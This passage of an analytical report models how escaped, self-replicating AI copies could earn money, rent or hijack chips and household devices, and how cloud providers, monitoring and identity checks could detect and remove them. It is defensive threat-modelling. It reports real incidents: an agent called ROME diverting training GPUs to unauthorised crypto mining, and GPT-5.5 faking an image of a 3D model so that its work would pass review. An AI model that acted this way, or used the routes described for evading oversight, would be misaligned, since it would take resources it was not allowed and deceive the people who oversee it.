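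Multiplying these success rates by the average project price gives a rough value for each attempt, since the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate doesn't fall on projects that took people longer. In July, an attempt by Fable 5 was worth about $100 (15.8% of $632.60), and the testers let it spend up to $150. Opus 4.8's attempts were worth $53 and GPT-5.5's $40, each with a cap of $50. Most attempts stayed under the cap, so some of these models may have made a small profit on paper. An attempt by Fable 5.2 would be worth about $261, well above even July's largest cap.

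A copy looking for work would do worse than this. An AI tested on the index is given each project, so it doesn't have to find or persuade a client, and the index leaves out jobs that involve dealing with clients directly. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about this index and two others in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an AI could do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

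AI systems are also poor judges of whether a client will pay. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the humans passed 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and used an image generator to fake the picture of it. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. A copy that used this kind of self-assessment to budget would expect two to three times its real income.

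### From surplus to growth

Suppose the $150-a-day copy attempts five projects a day at the median price of $200, and gives each new copy $1,500 to cover its first ten days. Then b is the daily surplus divided by $1,500. The table uses the automation rates of four Claude models but keeps the hardware at two H100s to separate the effect of better work from that of bigger machines. The last column applies the 4% daily removal rate from the earlier example.

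| Projects accepted | Income per day | Surplus per day | b | Doubling time, no removals | Doubling time, 4% removed daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (Opus 4.8) | $83 | −$67 | 0 | none | shrinks |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $158 | $8 | 0.005 | 130 days | shrinks |
| 21.3% (Opus 5.5) | $213 | $63 | 0.042 | 17 days | about a year |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $413 | $263 | 0.175 | 4 days | 5 days |

Near the break-even point, a small improvement in the work makes a large difference to growth. Between the second and third rows, income rises by about a third and the surplus rises eightfold. The population goes from shrinking to just replacing the copies lost at the 4% removal rate. The exact point where it stops shrinking is unreliable, because five jobs a day is a guess. A copy that found only one client a day would lose money in every row.

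Savings policy matters almost as much as income. If each copy held 90 days' expenses instead of ten, b in the bottom row would drop from 0.175 to under 0.02, and a population with Fable 5.2's earnings would shrink if the removal rate were 4%.

### A simulated fleet that paid its own rent

Dogariu and Pouwelse's September 2026 paper comes closest to testing the earning and replication loops together. Each node is an ordinary rented server that shares openly licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet and follows fixed rules, with no AI model involved. Every twelve hours, it checks its funds and then extends its lease, starts a child node or does nothing. A node with less than two days left on its lease sends its remaining money to the richest node it can find and lets its lease expire.

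The researchers ran the real software on one workstation, with simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market. Rent was 98 euros per 30 days, so a node had to earn 3.27 euros a day to break even. Renting two H100s costs dozens of times more.

In the first run, the fleet had 10,000 euros and no income. It grew to 33 nodes within 25 days and then stopped growing. The first node expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. The nodes ran for a total of 3,061 days, almost exactly what 10,000 euros buys at 3.27 euros per node per day. Without income, starting capital buys a fixed amount of running time, and replication only determines how quickly the fleet uses it up. A million dollars would keep 100 of the $150-a-day copies running for about 67 days.

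In the second run, the nodes had income, and the fleet survived until the workstation crashed after 510 simulated days. There were 268 births and 190 deaths, and the fleet mostly stayed between 40 and 80 nodes. The researchers limited its size because the workstation could not handle many more nodes. They stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 nodes and restarted it when the number fell to 40.

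The nodes failed for lack of money, since nobody in the simulation was trying to take them down. The median node lasted 60 days, even though the researchers had set income at ten times the rent to make up for the roughly half of all payments that their overloaded Bitcoin network lost. Payments varied from node to node, and many nodes expired before they had received enough to renew. A small number that did well early on kept the fleet going by starting most of the replacements. So average income can be well above break-even while most copies go bankrupt.

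Pooling money would reduce this waste. Qu and colleagues consider both copies that share one wallet and copies that each keep their own. A shared wallet would cover the costs of unlucky copies during a bad month, but it would also put the whole population's money in one place, where somebody could block it.

The nodes differed in how much money they held in reserve before creating a child node. Those that held less reproduced about 50% faster while income was flowing, and they did not die more often during the pauses. Dogariu and Pouwelse suspect that the pauses were too short for larger reserves to help. If that pattern held for an escaped AI while income was good, copies with the smallest reserves would become the most common, and a long slump would then do more damage to the population.

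The simulation can't show whether a larger fleet would find enough customers, because the total payout rose in proportion to the number of nodes, with eighty receiving about twice as much as forty. Dogariu and Pouwelse leave the question of who would pay, and why, to future work. They also note that all the nodes rented from the same marketplace, so a price increase or an outage there would affect them all.

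### Stronger models on bigger machines

More capable models earn more, but they often need more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and in practice needs a server with eight H100s. The server costs $566 a day, or about $575 with the same storage and fees. If a copy of this model attempted five $200 projects a day and had 41.3% of them accepted, it would earn $413 a day on average and lose $162. It would need to attempt seven a day to break even, while a two-chip copy with a 21.3% acceptance rate would need only four.

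The larger model is far more profitable than the smaller one if it can win better-paid work. At the average project price of $633, the same five attempts would bring in about $1,306 a day. Greater capability therefore eases the limit on growth most when valuable work is plentiful. If a copy can find only small jobs, a cheap model that is just good enough may grow faster than a strong one.

The cost of a given level of capability has kept falling, but the recent savings come from the models rather than from cheaper chip rental. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.81 in December 2025, and rents have since levelled off or risen. Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Remote Labor Index in November than Fable 5 had in July, even though Fable had been the more expensive of Anthropic's two lines. Anthropic's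 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, less than the previous version.

Open-weight models, which an escaped AI could run without stealing anything, are cheaper still. Ornn estimates that the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. The best closed models still outperform every open-weight model, but Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 43.4% of Snorkel AI's professional tasks, level with Opus 5.5 and just behind the leader's 45.9%. If open-weight models' earnings are roughly in line with their scores, a copy that can find steady work could already break even, and each release makes this easier.

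### When copies bid up their own rent

Rent slows the growth of a small population, but the rent per copy stays the same as the population grows. If a hundred copies ran on two H100s each, the hundredth would pay the same $141.60 a day as the first. Ten thousand copies would need 20,000 H100s. At some population size, which depends on the stock of chips, the copies' own demand would start to raise the price. Rent would then act as negative feedback, slowing growth more as the population grew.

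The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%, as AI companies rushed to secure computing power, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rentals without a contract sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had machines held on to them, so a copy with money could still have found nothing to rent.

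A 40% price increase would add $57 a day to the cost of the two-chip copy. In the table's third row, that would cut the surplus from $63 to about $6 and growth by 90%. In the bottom row, it would cut growth by only 22%. The feedback would therefore slow copies that barely cover their costs much more than copies that earn well, which could keep bidding after other customers had given up.

Copies could also move to older chips if newer ones became too expensive. Ornn found that running gpt-oss-120b under ordinary load cost $0.29 per million tokens on the A100, less than half the $0.64 it cost on the H100, the next generation. But A100s are getting harder to rent. The share already rented out rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026.

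Income could also fall as the population grows, if copies compete for the same clients. Lower pay would reduce the surplus, just as higher rent would.

### Machines that somebody else pays for

Almost none of this applies to a copy on a hijacked machine. Without rent and storage, the example budget falls from $150 a day to $7.40 for tools and fees, and a copy that could manage without those would need no income. The Toronto worm earned nothing in any of its 15 releases. A copy on a hijacked machine also doesn't have to save up before it replicates, so b depends on how often its attempts succeed and how long they take.

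When a copy runs on hijacked hardware, the owner bears the cost. Two H100s currently rent for about $4,250 a month, and an owner who is paying that much, or could be renting the chips to someone else, has a good reason to find out what is using them. Expensive hardware therefore probably raises the removal rate of hijacked copies, whereas it lowers b for rented ones.

An AI could also combine the two, using income from hijacked machines to rent others. With no rent to pay, even the blog-writing agent could save more than $21 of its $29 a day. After about 70 days, it would have enough to pay for a rented copy's first ten days.

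## Hardware supply: how many machines could run it

Each copy needs a machine, rented or hijacked, with enough memory to hold the model. The number of such machines limits how many copies can run at once.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and is based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much power as New York City uses.

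The stock has grown a lot since then. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, and the summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Eleven months at the central rate would bring the stock to about 45 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026, with a range of 37 million to 55 million across the interval. These totals add up sales, so they probably include some chips that have failed or are not yet plugged in.

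Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If that share hasn't changed, everybody else owns about 13 million H100-equivalents today. Their share has shrunk, but the total grew so fast that the number of chips they own rose roughly sixfold in less than two years.

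The company using a chip often doesn't own it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and that Google rents out much of its stock or uses it outside its AI laboratory. A chip in a big company's data centre may therefore be available to any customer the company accepts.

### From chips to copies

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory, which matters more for estimating the maximum number of copies that could run. A slow chip can still run a model, but a machine with too little memory can't unless it shares the work with other machines.

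The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. At eight bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with 122 billion parameters needs about 122 gigabytes. Using four bits per parameter halves that but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. The machine also needs memory for the text the agent is working on, and long tasks need more.

Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model costed in the previous section, has 119 gigabytes of weights and needs two H100s. If every H100-equivalent were an actual H100, the world's stock could hold about 22 million copies. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller model and two larger ones. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and the largest model in the table reflects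 that figure.

| Model | Weights | H100s per copy | Copies on all 45 million | Copies on the 13 million outside the five largest owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 1 | 45 million | 13 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 | 22 million | 6.5 million |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 | 5.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 5 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 32 | 1.4 million | 400,000 |

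These counts are rough. Nvidia's B300, which now makes up most of the computing capacity the company sells, has 288 gigabytes of memory and is more than twice as fast as an H100. One B300 could hold two copies of Qwen3.5-122B's weights, so newer chips raise the upper limit somewhat. But the stock includes chips from five makers, and software written for one maker's chips often needs changes before it runs on another's.

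A ceiling this high would do little to slow a small population. At the previous section's best-case doubling time of five days, ten copies would take about 105 days to reach 22 million. If only 1% of the chips were within reach, the ceiling would be about 220,000 copies, and the population would reach it in about 72 days, only about a month sooner.

### How scarcity slows growth before the ceiling

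Most AI chips are already in use. Ornn found that 90% of A100s were busy. If the same were true of all AI chips, the idle ones would amount to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to run about 2.2 million copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

A population would slow down well before it filled those machines. Suppose that copies look for machines at random, as the Code Red worm did, and that K is the number of copies the idle machines could hold. The share still free is 1 − N/K, and the growth equation becomes:

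dN/dt = N(b(1 − N/K) − d)

Growth stops when the number of copies, N, reaches K(1 − d/b), where K is the ceiling. With the invented rates used earlier, b = 0.10 and d = 0.04, that is 60% of the ceiling, or about 1.3 million copies. By the time half the idle machines are taken, growth has slowed from 6% a day to 1%. If the AI becomes capable enough to raise b to 0.30, growth continues to 87% of the ceiling.

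At 10,000 copies, though, this feedback would be too small to notice. The copies would have taken less than half a percent of the idle machines, and b would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.0995.

The shortage would raise prices for copies that rent hardware and the removal rate for copies on hijacked machines. An owner loses nothing when a copy occupies an idle chip, and may not look at that chip for weeks. Once the idle chips are gone, the next copy has to take capacity that is in use, which slows the owner's work. Losing two H100s would take a quarter of the capacity of a laboratory that has eight, but only 0.002% of the capacity of a company that has 100,000. The company would need automatic monitoring to notice the loss.

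Scarcity can both lower b and raise d, but only when copies occupy a substantial share of the machines they can reach. That happens early if they can reach only one university's cluster, and very late if they can reach the whole rental market.

### Running a model on household devices

Everything so far assumes data-centre chips. On 12 October 2026, two researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published experiments on much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

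In one experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters got inference (running a trained model) working on 8 of 9 unfamiliar hardware types. An ordinary worm spreads only to the kinds of machine its author prepared for, so this ability could considerably increase the number of devices an escaped AI could use.

Another study tested whether the hardware was good enough. The researchers bought 15 TV boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

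That is about 34,000 tokens a day. Kimi 3.1 Pro wrote about 70,000 tokens per task in Snorkel AI's test of professional work, so the 15 boxes would need about two days just to generate the text for one such task. A copy this slow could earn little money, although it would not have to pay for computing on hijacked devices.

Splitting a model across machines also makes a copy more fragile. If each machine had a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, a group of 15 would have a 14% chance of losing at least one. Without a replacement, the copy would last about a week on average, compared with about 100 days for a copy on a single machine with the same daily risk.

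The third experiment tested whether a self-copying program could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed the program on one computer and tasked it with finding the others and setting up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Smaller ones managed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

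Copies could also help their successors by leaving notes. Nolan reports that when small models did this, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In Palisade's experiments, by contrast, later hops had succeeded less often than the first. If notes work as well outside the laboratory, b would rise from one generation to the next even if the model did not improve.

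Even so, each copy would probably take a day or more to make, and Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. A population that doubles every three days when nobody removes copies has a b of about 0.23. Defenders would have to clear more than 23% of the copies every day for the population to shrink, which would be hard when people don't know that their television box is running one.

### What the critics dispute

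Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still fell short of its headline claim.

Zhou and Freeman concede part of this. They left a debugging port open on the emulated devices, so they describe the spreading results as an upper bound. They also write, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". It matters less that the AI was instructed to spread, because the experiment, like Palisade's, measured its ability to do so rather than its inclination.

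A more serious objection, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records among the critics' complaints, is that the model that directed the spread ran elsewhere. The devices received a working AI model, but not the one that had made the decisions, so by the definition used here GLM-5.2 did not make eight copies of itself. The case resembled the Toronto worm, most of whose replicas depended on a model running on another machine. Switching off the directing model would presumably have stopped the spread.

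The models in the study that can direct the whole process are too large for the devices, and the smaller ones that come closer to fitting can't yet direct it reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small self-copying models may be possible soon after. But the test provides an open port, so a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on it would still need a way to break into devices.

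In Saxton's home experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters fitted easily on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and wrote about 13 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as the 15 boxes ran the much larger Gemma. It passed six of eight simple checks, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that didn't exist, after being told that it could control exactly three devices. A version four times the size would have needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the computer had only 3 to spare. Six prompts on one board prove little in general, but they show how quickly memory runs out on small computers.

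Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". The insecure devices, at least, are familiar. Criminals have used them for years to build botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices controlled as a group without their owners' consent.

### Two million boxes, forty chips

The Kimwolf botnet, which infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes, gives an idea of the largest population such hardware could support. (It was still active in August 2026 despite a seizure in March and an arrest in May, according to Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*.) If an AI ran on all two million boxes in groups of 15, at the speed Anthropic measured, the total output would be:

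2,000,000 ÷ 15 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that Anthropic's researchers estimate the whole botnet has about as much computing power as 40 H100s. That is consistent with an output of 52,000 tokens a second if one H100 produces about 1,300, as Ornn's costs for gpt-oss-120b suggest. At $0.64 per million tokens and a rent of $2.74 to $2.95 an hour, an H100 must produce roughly 1,200 to 1,300 tokens a second, so 52,000 would take 41 to 44 chips. Gpt-oss-120b is a different model from Gemma, so the close match is partly luck, but the estimate is about the right size.

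If anything, 52,000 is an overestimate. The 15 boxes in the experiment were on one network, but few homes have more than one or two boxes, so most groups would have to pass data between households over the internet, which is slower.

The botnet would have about 133,000 groups of machines each running a copy of the model, but together they would do only as much work as about a millionth of the world's AI chips, or as much computing power as a customer could rent for about $2,800 a day. One H100 does as much work as more than 3,000 groups. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of what an escaped AI could do. If it moved from data centres to television boxes, it could have a thousand times as many copies and still lose most of its working capacity.

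Other botnets would not change this estimate much. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) describes one with more than 450,000 active devices on a single account. By the same arithmetic, these devices are equivalent to about nine H100s.

Household devices matter more for survival. A cloud provider can switch off the copies in its data centres, but Zhou and Freeman point out that nobody could shut down a population on household devices from one central place. Internet providers might notice large files moving between devices that normally never communicate. Still, Anthropic advises people to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

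An AI could conceivably use both household devices and data-centre machines. A small, slow population on household devices could survive the loss of every data-centre copy and later start new ones. To do so, the small models would have to be able to find and set up a data-centre machine, which they cannot yet do.

### How well anyone can track the chips

If governments knew where every powerful chip was, they could at least list the places to search, but the public data don't show which building a chip is in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the largest American cloud companies, the developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a single group, and Epoch acknowledges that its data omit some of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use.

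Chip smuggling is a harder test of tracking, because the United States has been trying to keep its best AI chips out of China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could hold 70,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B.

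Even specialists could not estimate the number to within a factor of ten, although each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and has to be physically carried across a border. The median is less than 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January figure. An estimate of the world's stock can therefore be nearly right even when the location of enough chips to run a large population of AIs is unknown.

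Smuggling is an imperfect comparison, though, because an escaped AI would use chips where they already are instead of moving them. Even a perfect register of locations would not show what each chip was running, which only the owner or the cloud provider can check. A register would help most in an emergency, when officials needed to know whom to call. Owners of smuggled chips would be the hardest to reach, and they would have a strong reason not to report a break-in.

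### Smaller models and larger ones

Over time, developers fit the same skill into less memory, so the same hardware could run more copies. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than Qwen3.5-122B, although it needs one H100 instead of two. The newsletter Newsroom Test reports that the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 matches the 26-billion version and runs on any laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. If the number of TV boxes needed falls in proportion to a model's size, a group of seven could replace the group of 15, and Kimwolf's two million devices would hold about 286,000 copies instead of 133,000.

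Laptops would matter far more than television boxes. People probably own hundreds of millions of laptops with enough memory, and many sit idle most of the day. Once a model that fits on a laptop can carry out the whole replication process, the number of data-centre chips will no longer limit how many copies can run.

The stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. If the memory needed for a given level of skill also halved each year, which is an assumption and not a measured rate, the number of copies the stock could hold would grow by a factor of 6.6 a year. A ceiling of 22 million copies would rise to about 145 million in a year.

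Far fewer machines could run the most capable models. Each copy of an escaped AI with 5 trillion parameters would need 32 linked H100s, whoever ran it. Nolan notes that models of this size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. Groups of 32 linked chips that are all free are harder to find than 32 separate free chips, because idle capacity is often scattered across many machines. The strongest models could therefore run out of suitable hardware while millions of single chips were still available.

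The number of machines an escaped AI could use depends heavily on how much skill it needs to grow. If a model of Qwen3.6-27B's size is good enough to find machines, break into them or pay for them, and keep running, then a larger, smarter model would gain little from its extra ability and could run on far fewer machines. If only frontier models can get past real defences, the usable hardware shrinks to large clusters, most of which belong to a few companies. An AI that could train a smaller version of itself might avoid this trade-off, but it would first need a large cluster for the training.

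## Cloud providers: quotas, identity checks and account closures

Cloud providers control an escaped AI's access to rented chips. They can check a new customer's identity and payment method, cap the number of chips the customer uses, monitor their activity, and close their account. A copy of the AI that rents its own machine has to get past all of these controls, but a copy using a stolen account skips the sign-up checks because the real customer has already passed them.

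### Opening and paying for an account

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen accounts, says new customers of its Azure cloud must provide an accurate name, location and contact details. Asking for a name is a much weaker check than requiring proof of it. Access to OpenAI's models through Azure is harder to get, because Microsoft decides which customers are eligible.

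Caps on chips usually prevent one account from holding the whole population, so an escaped AI would have to keep opening accounts as it grew. Suppose an account may run eight H100s, enough for four copies of Qwen3.5-122B. Ten copies would need three accounts and 10,000 copies would need 2,500, so the number of accounts per copy barely changes. If each account took $200 worth of effort to open, sign-up would add $50 to the $1,500 cost of a new copy in the earlier example, and b would fall by about 3%. If only one application in ten succeeded, sign-up would add $500 per copy and b would fall by a quarter.

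None of the models in the 2025 RepliBench tests passed the identity check, so a provider that enforced one would have kept them out. But a model that can pass the check once can probably pass it again. A fairly small gain in skill can therefore turn the check from a complete barrier to growth into a modest cost for each copy.

Payment checks do less to stop a copy that can pay. They matter more when the payment is fraudulent, but they may catch the fraud late. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, customers are billed for some services afterwards, based on use, so a bad payment might not be discovered until the bill is due.

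### Caps on scarce chips

Large providers commonly limit how many data-centre chips a new account can run, and raise the limit on request. The limit applies to each account, so it doesn't cap the total number of copies across accounts. It restricts large models most. A copy with 5 trillion parameters needs 32 linked H100s, so an account limited to eight chips would need a higher limit before it could run one. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, so its account might never need an increase.

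Because chips are scarce, Nvidia has recently gained some say over who can rent them as well. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. The lists could help investigators trace a large customer across several providers, but a false company name would look like any other entry.

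### What monitoring noticed at Alibaba

Usage monitoring has already caught an AI agent taking computing power without permission. While a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that the first sign was an alert from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which flagged unusual network traffic, including patterns typical of mining.

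The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the alerts recurred over several training runs with no obvious pattern. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was using tools and running code. In one incident, ROME had opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. In another, it had diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs. The team responded by tightening the agent's restrictions.

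ROME was running on its developers' own account, so it was not an escaped AI and was much easier to catch. The team had a record of what the agent did, and mining produces recognisable traffic. A provider that rents an H100 to a stranger has no such record, and running a language model is one of the most ordinary uses of the chip. Monitoring should therefore work fairly well against a copy that mines cryptocurrency or attacks other machines, and poorly against one that pays for its servers and does freelance work.

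Providers can see more of what customers do with an AI model when they supply the model themselves. On Azure's OpenAI service, Microsoft filters what customers send and receive, and looks for patterns of abuse over time. Those filters don't cover a customer who rents a bare machine and installs a model on it, as an escaped AI running its own weights would.

### Stolen access to AI models

Criminals got into even the monitored service. According to Microsoft, they used exposed credentials to enter customers' accounts, altered the AI services and resold access to others. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls their network Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court, and in February 2025 it named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint alleges that the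 defendants generated thousands of harmful images. One unverified tip to Microsoft's lawyers described a service with more than 3,500 users.

The group used legitimate customers' accounts, so none of the sign-up checks applied. Microsoft obtained a court order and seized a website the group depended on, which Microsoft says disrupted the operation. Some members then began blaming each other, and several people emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Microsoft considers this evidence of deterrence. That may be right, but copies of an AI would not face prison and perhaps would have no reason to inform on one another, so the seizure would be the useful part of this response against an escaped AI.

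The best public account of how long stolen access can last is from METR (2026), a group whose predecessor coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys from a personal server that a researcher had exposed by mistake. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of access to public AI models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the sum is what the credits would have sold for, not a cash loss (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

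That is roughly $29,000 a day, which would rent machines for about 190 of the $150-a-day copies from the earlier example. (The attackers couldn't have used it that way, since the key gave access to models on their developer's machines. For an escaped AI, such a key would provide a stronger model's labour without adding a copy.)

Nobody noticed the theft for three weeks because it resembled METR's normal work. Staff often use very large numbers of tokens, and they were used to odd error messages when testing unreleased models. The internal dashboard did not show all staff when requests were hitting the developer's rate limits. There was no bill to alert them, and keys of that type could not have spending limits at the time. Once staff realised that the extra use was not part of an evaluation, they traced its source, cut off access and replaced the credentials. METR has since added spending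 alerts wherever it can.

If copies on stolen accounts lasted 21 days on average, the removal rate would be about 4.8% a day, close to the invented 4% used earlier. With b = 0.175, the figure for Fable 5.2's acceptance rate, the reproduction number would be about 3.7 and the population would grow quickly. With b = 0.042, the figure for Opus 5.5, the reproduction number would be about 0.9 and the population would shrink. However, one theft is weak evidence for an average, and this victim was unusual. A small company that normally spends a few hundred dollars a month would surely have noticed $29,000 a day sooner.

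Theft from a single account tends to become harder to hide as it grows. But a larger AI population need not make the theft from each account easier to detect if the number of stolen accounts grows too. More capable AI could also make theft easier. In May 2026, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models made heavy use of AI agents to probe METR's public systems. The investigation found no sign that they reached any non-public data, but METR had to take nearly all its public services offline while it checked.

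### Why larger populations are easier to suspend

Noticing a suspicious account is only part of a provider's problem, because it also has to decide whether the suspicion is good enough to cut off a customer. That decision gets easier as copies multiply. Suppose a provider has 100,000 innocent customers and an automatic test that flags 80% of copies but also 1% of innocent customers. With one copy per account, the results would be:

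| Copies | Copies flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 89% |

No provider would suspend a thousand paying customers to catch eight copies. It might pay staff to review the flagged accounts, but they would spend nearly all their time on innocent customers. At 10,000 copies, the provider could suspend flagged accounts first and hear appeals later, so the removal rate could be many times higher with the same test.

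Finding one copy can also help a provider find others, because copies run the same model and may behave alike. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each day, and each day with a discovery lets the provider find and shut down half the copies on its machines. With ten copies, the average removal rate is about 0.5% a day. With 1,000, a discovery is more likely than not on any day, and the average removal rate is about 32% a day. If b is 0.10 and there are no other losses, growth stops at about 220 copies.

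This would be a much stronger limit than the supply of chips, but it would apply to each provider separately. Twenty providers working alone would hold about 4,500 copies in total. If they immediately shared what they found and could all act on it, the total would fall back to about 220. That would require the provider that discovers a copy to tell the others quickly, and the others to act on evidence about a customer they had no complaint against.

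A more capable AI could raise the limit by earning more and by being harder to detect. If better earnings raised b to 0.30, growth at a single provider would continue to about 920 copies. If the copies were also half as likely to give themselves away, it would continue to about 1,800, eight times the original limit, though the same feedback would still constrain it.

### What the law requires

The United States has tried for several years to make cloud providers verify their customers, with only partial results. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a general rule under Executive Order 13984 that would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it.

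The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal lacked a coherent scope and gave providers too little guidance on what would count as compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse, based on good cybersecurity practice, would work better than identity checks. The evidence on stolen accounts gives the Chamber's argument some support, since verifying a customer does not stop a thief from taking over the account later. The argument is weaker for an AI that opens its own accounts, because the identity check may be the only time anyone asks who the customer is.

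The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* had recorded no further step by April 2026, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as never finalised.

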